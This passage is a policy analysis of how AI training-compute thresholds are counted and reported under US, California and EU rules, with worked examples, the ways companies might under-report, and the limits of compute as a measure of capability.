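The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. BIS's proposal counted fine-tuning as training but did not tell companies to add up the computation from successive stages. California's rule does, as does the EU's, which also counts the computation used to generate non-public synthetic data.

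Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model, 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data. Six months after release, the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 to update the model.

| Counting rule | Total at release | Total after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single stage (one reading of BIS's proposal) | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| All training stages (California) | 8.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
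| All training stages and private artificial data (EU) | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

At release, the model exceeds 10^26 under the EU's rule but not under California's. This makes no legal difference while the EU's threshold is 10^25. But if the EU raised it to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, the two laws would cover different models despite having the same threshold. The model would pass California's threshold only with its update, so an analyst relying on California's reports would date it six months late.

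A model that passes from one company to another can go unreported in the United States. Suppose that company A trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and company B uses 4 × 10^25 more to modify it, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26. Neither company would have to report under California's law, because neither has used more than 10^26 operations itself. In the EU, both would have to notify the Commission, company B because its modification used more than a third of the original compute. The Commission would probably receive figures of 9 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25, and would have to add them to find the total compute used for the model.

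Even within the EU, the rule for counting training compute changes as models grow. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the wider total applies only to systemic-risk models and to deciding whether a model is one. For smaller models, training compute means only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A developer following these guidelines might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP for updates and 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data one year, and enter only 6 × 10^24 in its technical records. If both amounts rose by half the next year, it would record the full total of 1.35 × 10^25. The recorded figure would have grown 2.25 times, although the developer's compute had grown only 1.5 times.

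### Fixed, raised and moving thresholds

Thresholds can distort a trend even if every company counts the same way. In the next example, five companies each release one model a year, using four times as much training compute as the year before. In year 1, the models use 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how many companies report each year, with the median compute of the reported models in brackets.

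| Threshold | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 1 (1.6 × 10^26) | 3 (3.2 × 10^26) | 5 (6.4 × 10^26) |
| Raised to 10^27 in year 3 | 1 (1.6 × 10^26) | 3 (3.2 × 10^26) | 2 (1.9 × 10^27) |
| A tenth of the year's largest model | 4 (6 × 10^25) | 4 (2.4 × 10^26) | 4 (9.6 × 10^26) |

With a fixed threshold, the number of reports rises from one to five and the median only doubles each year, because smaller models keep joining the sample. If the government raises the threshold in year 3, the number of reports falls and the median jumps sixfold. A moving threshold gives the correct fourfold growth here because it covers the same companies every year. Tracking the largest reported model gives the correct growth under all three rules.

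Real counts will probably rise in the same way, because Kumar and Manning's forecast of a growing number of models above 10^26 FLOP does not depend on companies changing how they report.

A moving threshold could be set at the wrong level if officials misjudged how much compute the largest model had used. If they believed it had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP when it had used 1.5 × 10^27, they would set the threshold at a third of the intended level. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead follow the overall trend among frontier models, which depends less on any one figure. A moving threshold would also make it harder for companies to plan, since a competitor's training run could change whether they had to report.

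Erben and colleagues think the EU's threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they want officials to review it twice a year. They think it may need to fall because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, or rise because society may adapt to abilities that once seemed dangerous and regulators can assess only so many models. These are sensible considerations for a safety regulator, but frequent changes would make trends harder to measure.

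The EU may soon have such a break in its data. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, and rules on energy reporting among the items it had put aside. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change as of April.

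Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, a threshold of 10^26 instead of 10^25 would cut the number of models covered by about two-thirds. Like BIS and California, the Commission could preserve its data series by still requiring a short report for models above the old threshold.

### Incentives to report less

Companies may also respond to the rules in ways that change the data, such as keeping a model below a threshold, dividing its training into parts, reporting late, or choosing the most flattering results to report.

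Critics have most often raised the first possibility. *GPAI Consultation*, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe's response to the EU's 2025 consultation, warned that a compute criterion "creates incentives to avoid regulation". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers. Developers have good commercial reasons to do all of these anyway, so the popularity of these methods is not evidence of avoidance. Nobody has publicly shown that a company chose a model's size to escape a reporting duty.

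Officials could test whether developers are keeping models below a threshold by looking for an unusual cluster just under it, much as economists look for clusters of taxpayers with incomes just below a higher tax band. For the EU's threshold, they could compare the number of models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP with the number between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. Twelve models in the lower range and three in the upper would be suspicious, particularly if the two ranges had contained similar numbers before the law. Independent estimates are too rough for this test, since an error of a factor of 3 could move a model from one range to the other. The EU's technical records would work better because they cover models on both sides of the threshold.

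A company near the threshold may also be able to avoid sending a notice by choosing which method to use. Suppose its hardware records imply 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP and its model's design implies 9.2 × 10^24. Both results are within the permitted error, so it could use the lower figure and send no notice. Requiring both calculations would reveal the difference.

Splitting a training run to avoid reporting would have worked best under BIS's proposal, if companies could treat each stage separately. California's SB 53 mostly prevents this by using a cumulative total, but corporate groups may still be able to avoid reporting because the law counts affiliates' revenue together and has no similar wording for their compute. If one subsidiary used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another used 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the group could argue that neither was a frontier developer. A court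 might well reject that argument. It would be weaker still in the EU, because the guidelines there include later development that someone else does on the provider's behalf.

Companies can divide hardware as well as training stages. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how a developer might train a dangerous model across many small clusters, none large enough for officials to monitor. One suggested remedy is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. Splitting training across small clusters is mainly a concern for governments that want to restrict training, but it would also make a register of large clusters less complete. So far, developers that have reportedly combined sites had ordinary reasons, such as getting more computing power.

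Late reports would distort estimates of how fast compute is growing, but not of how much is used. Suppose a company's compute grows fivefold in a year, and it sends its first notice on time but its second three months late. An analyst using the notice dates would calculate annual growth of about 3.6 times. Including the training start date in each notice would prevent this error, but the guidelines do not require it.

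Lateness is also hard to prove, because the EU's two-week deadline starts when a company knows its model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main pre-training run begins, but their estimate is based on little public information. There is no public evidence of late compute notices, although major providers were slow to publish their training-data summaries.

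Developers' favourable descriptions of their own models are a bigger problem for test results than for compute. A developer can run ten tests and truthfully summarize only the three that make its model look safest. The known evidence is of incomplete answers, such as the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic first volunteered to the AI Office, rather than flattering ones.

The usual reply to these concerns is that penalties deter companies from misreporting. This argument is fairly strong in the EU. The maximum fine there is 3% of annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with turnover of $20 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which could cost a company more than the fine. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If a company thought it had a 5% chance of being caught,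 the expected penalty would be up to $30 million in the EU and $50,000 per violation in California.

But penalties deter false statements, and companies can do most of what is described here without making one. A company can lawfully train a smaller model, choose the lower of two reasonable estimates, or publish only its best results. More specific questions would do more to prevent this than larger fines.

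### Whether training compute still measures progress

Even if developers report compute honestly, officials might learn less about AI from the figures than they once did. Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines what a model can do "empirically false at the frontier". Developers can now improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, letting it make repeated attempts, or connecting it to software tools and a lasting memory. They can also compress its abilities into a much smaller model. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model does enough computation when it answers.

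Using a model can take computation on the same scale as training it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token does about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. Writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes 10^16 operations, and 100 attempts at the same task take 10^18. Doing this for 100 million tasks would take 10^26 operations, none of which counts towards any of the thresholds.

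*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that developers used about four times as much compute for running models as for training them, and predicts that the imbalance will grow. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and serving users in 2025, which suggests a smaller gap at that company. Either way, the paper makes a reasonable case that any measure of a model's potential should include the computation it does when answering.

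Small modifications are also easy to miss. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning usually takes very little compute. Even a cumulative compute total would therefore barely change if fine-tuning gave a model an important new ability.

These developments weaken some compute figures more than others. Growth in reinforcement learning mostly affects figures that cover only pre-training, since a cumulative rule can include reinforcement learning compute. Distillation weakens the EU's figures because its guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent model, but the Commission could change that. No measure of training can capture the compute used when a model runs. The EU's voluntary documentation form includes the compute a finished model needs for a sample task, so the AI Office could track the compute used per answer, but not how many answers users request.

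Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Ansari still considers the thresholds a useful first screen. Erben and colleagues call training compute the best available indicator before release, since a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. They also argue that a developer cannot easily escape the limits that a small training budget puts on a model's abilities. The case for compute thresholds is strongest for early warning, because once a model exists, tests are better evidence of what it can do.

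The AI Office already considers more than compute. In November 2026 it presented a review of technological developments to the AI Act's advisory forum. According to Uuk, the review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

Compute data are still useful to forecasters when the link between compute and ability weakens, but they have to be interpreted differently. Suppose the largest training run only doubled in a year instead of growing fivefold, while scores on an unchanged set of tests kept rising at their old pace. Officials with both kinds of data could conclude that developers were getting more of their gains from better methods or from computation done when models are used. With test scores alone, they could not tell whether progress depended on ever-larger training runs, which companies may eventually be unable to afford.

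It would also help to know why compute was growing. Erben and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes growth since 2018 roughly equally to faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. If each contributed equally to growth of 4.5 times a year, each would increase about 1.65 times annually. A 90-day training run would then last more than 400 days after three years. Most developers would not want to wait that long for a model, which limits growth from longer runs but not from more chips.

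Erben and colleagues wanted the EU's notices to include the training time, the number and type of chips, their expected utilization and the model's basic design. They also recommended three notices per model: one before training, a more detailed one when training ends, and another when the model is final. The Commission adopted neither idea in its guidelines.

The most useful addition would be separate compute figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning, other fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Analysts could then calculate total compute under any jurisdiction's rule, and recalculate old totals when a rule changed. They could also see whether developers were moving compute from pre-training to later stages, which a single total does not show.
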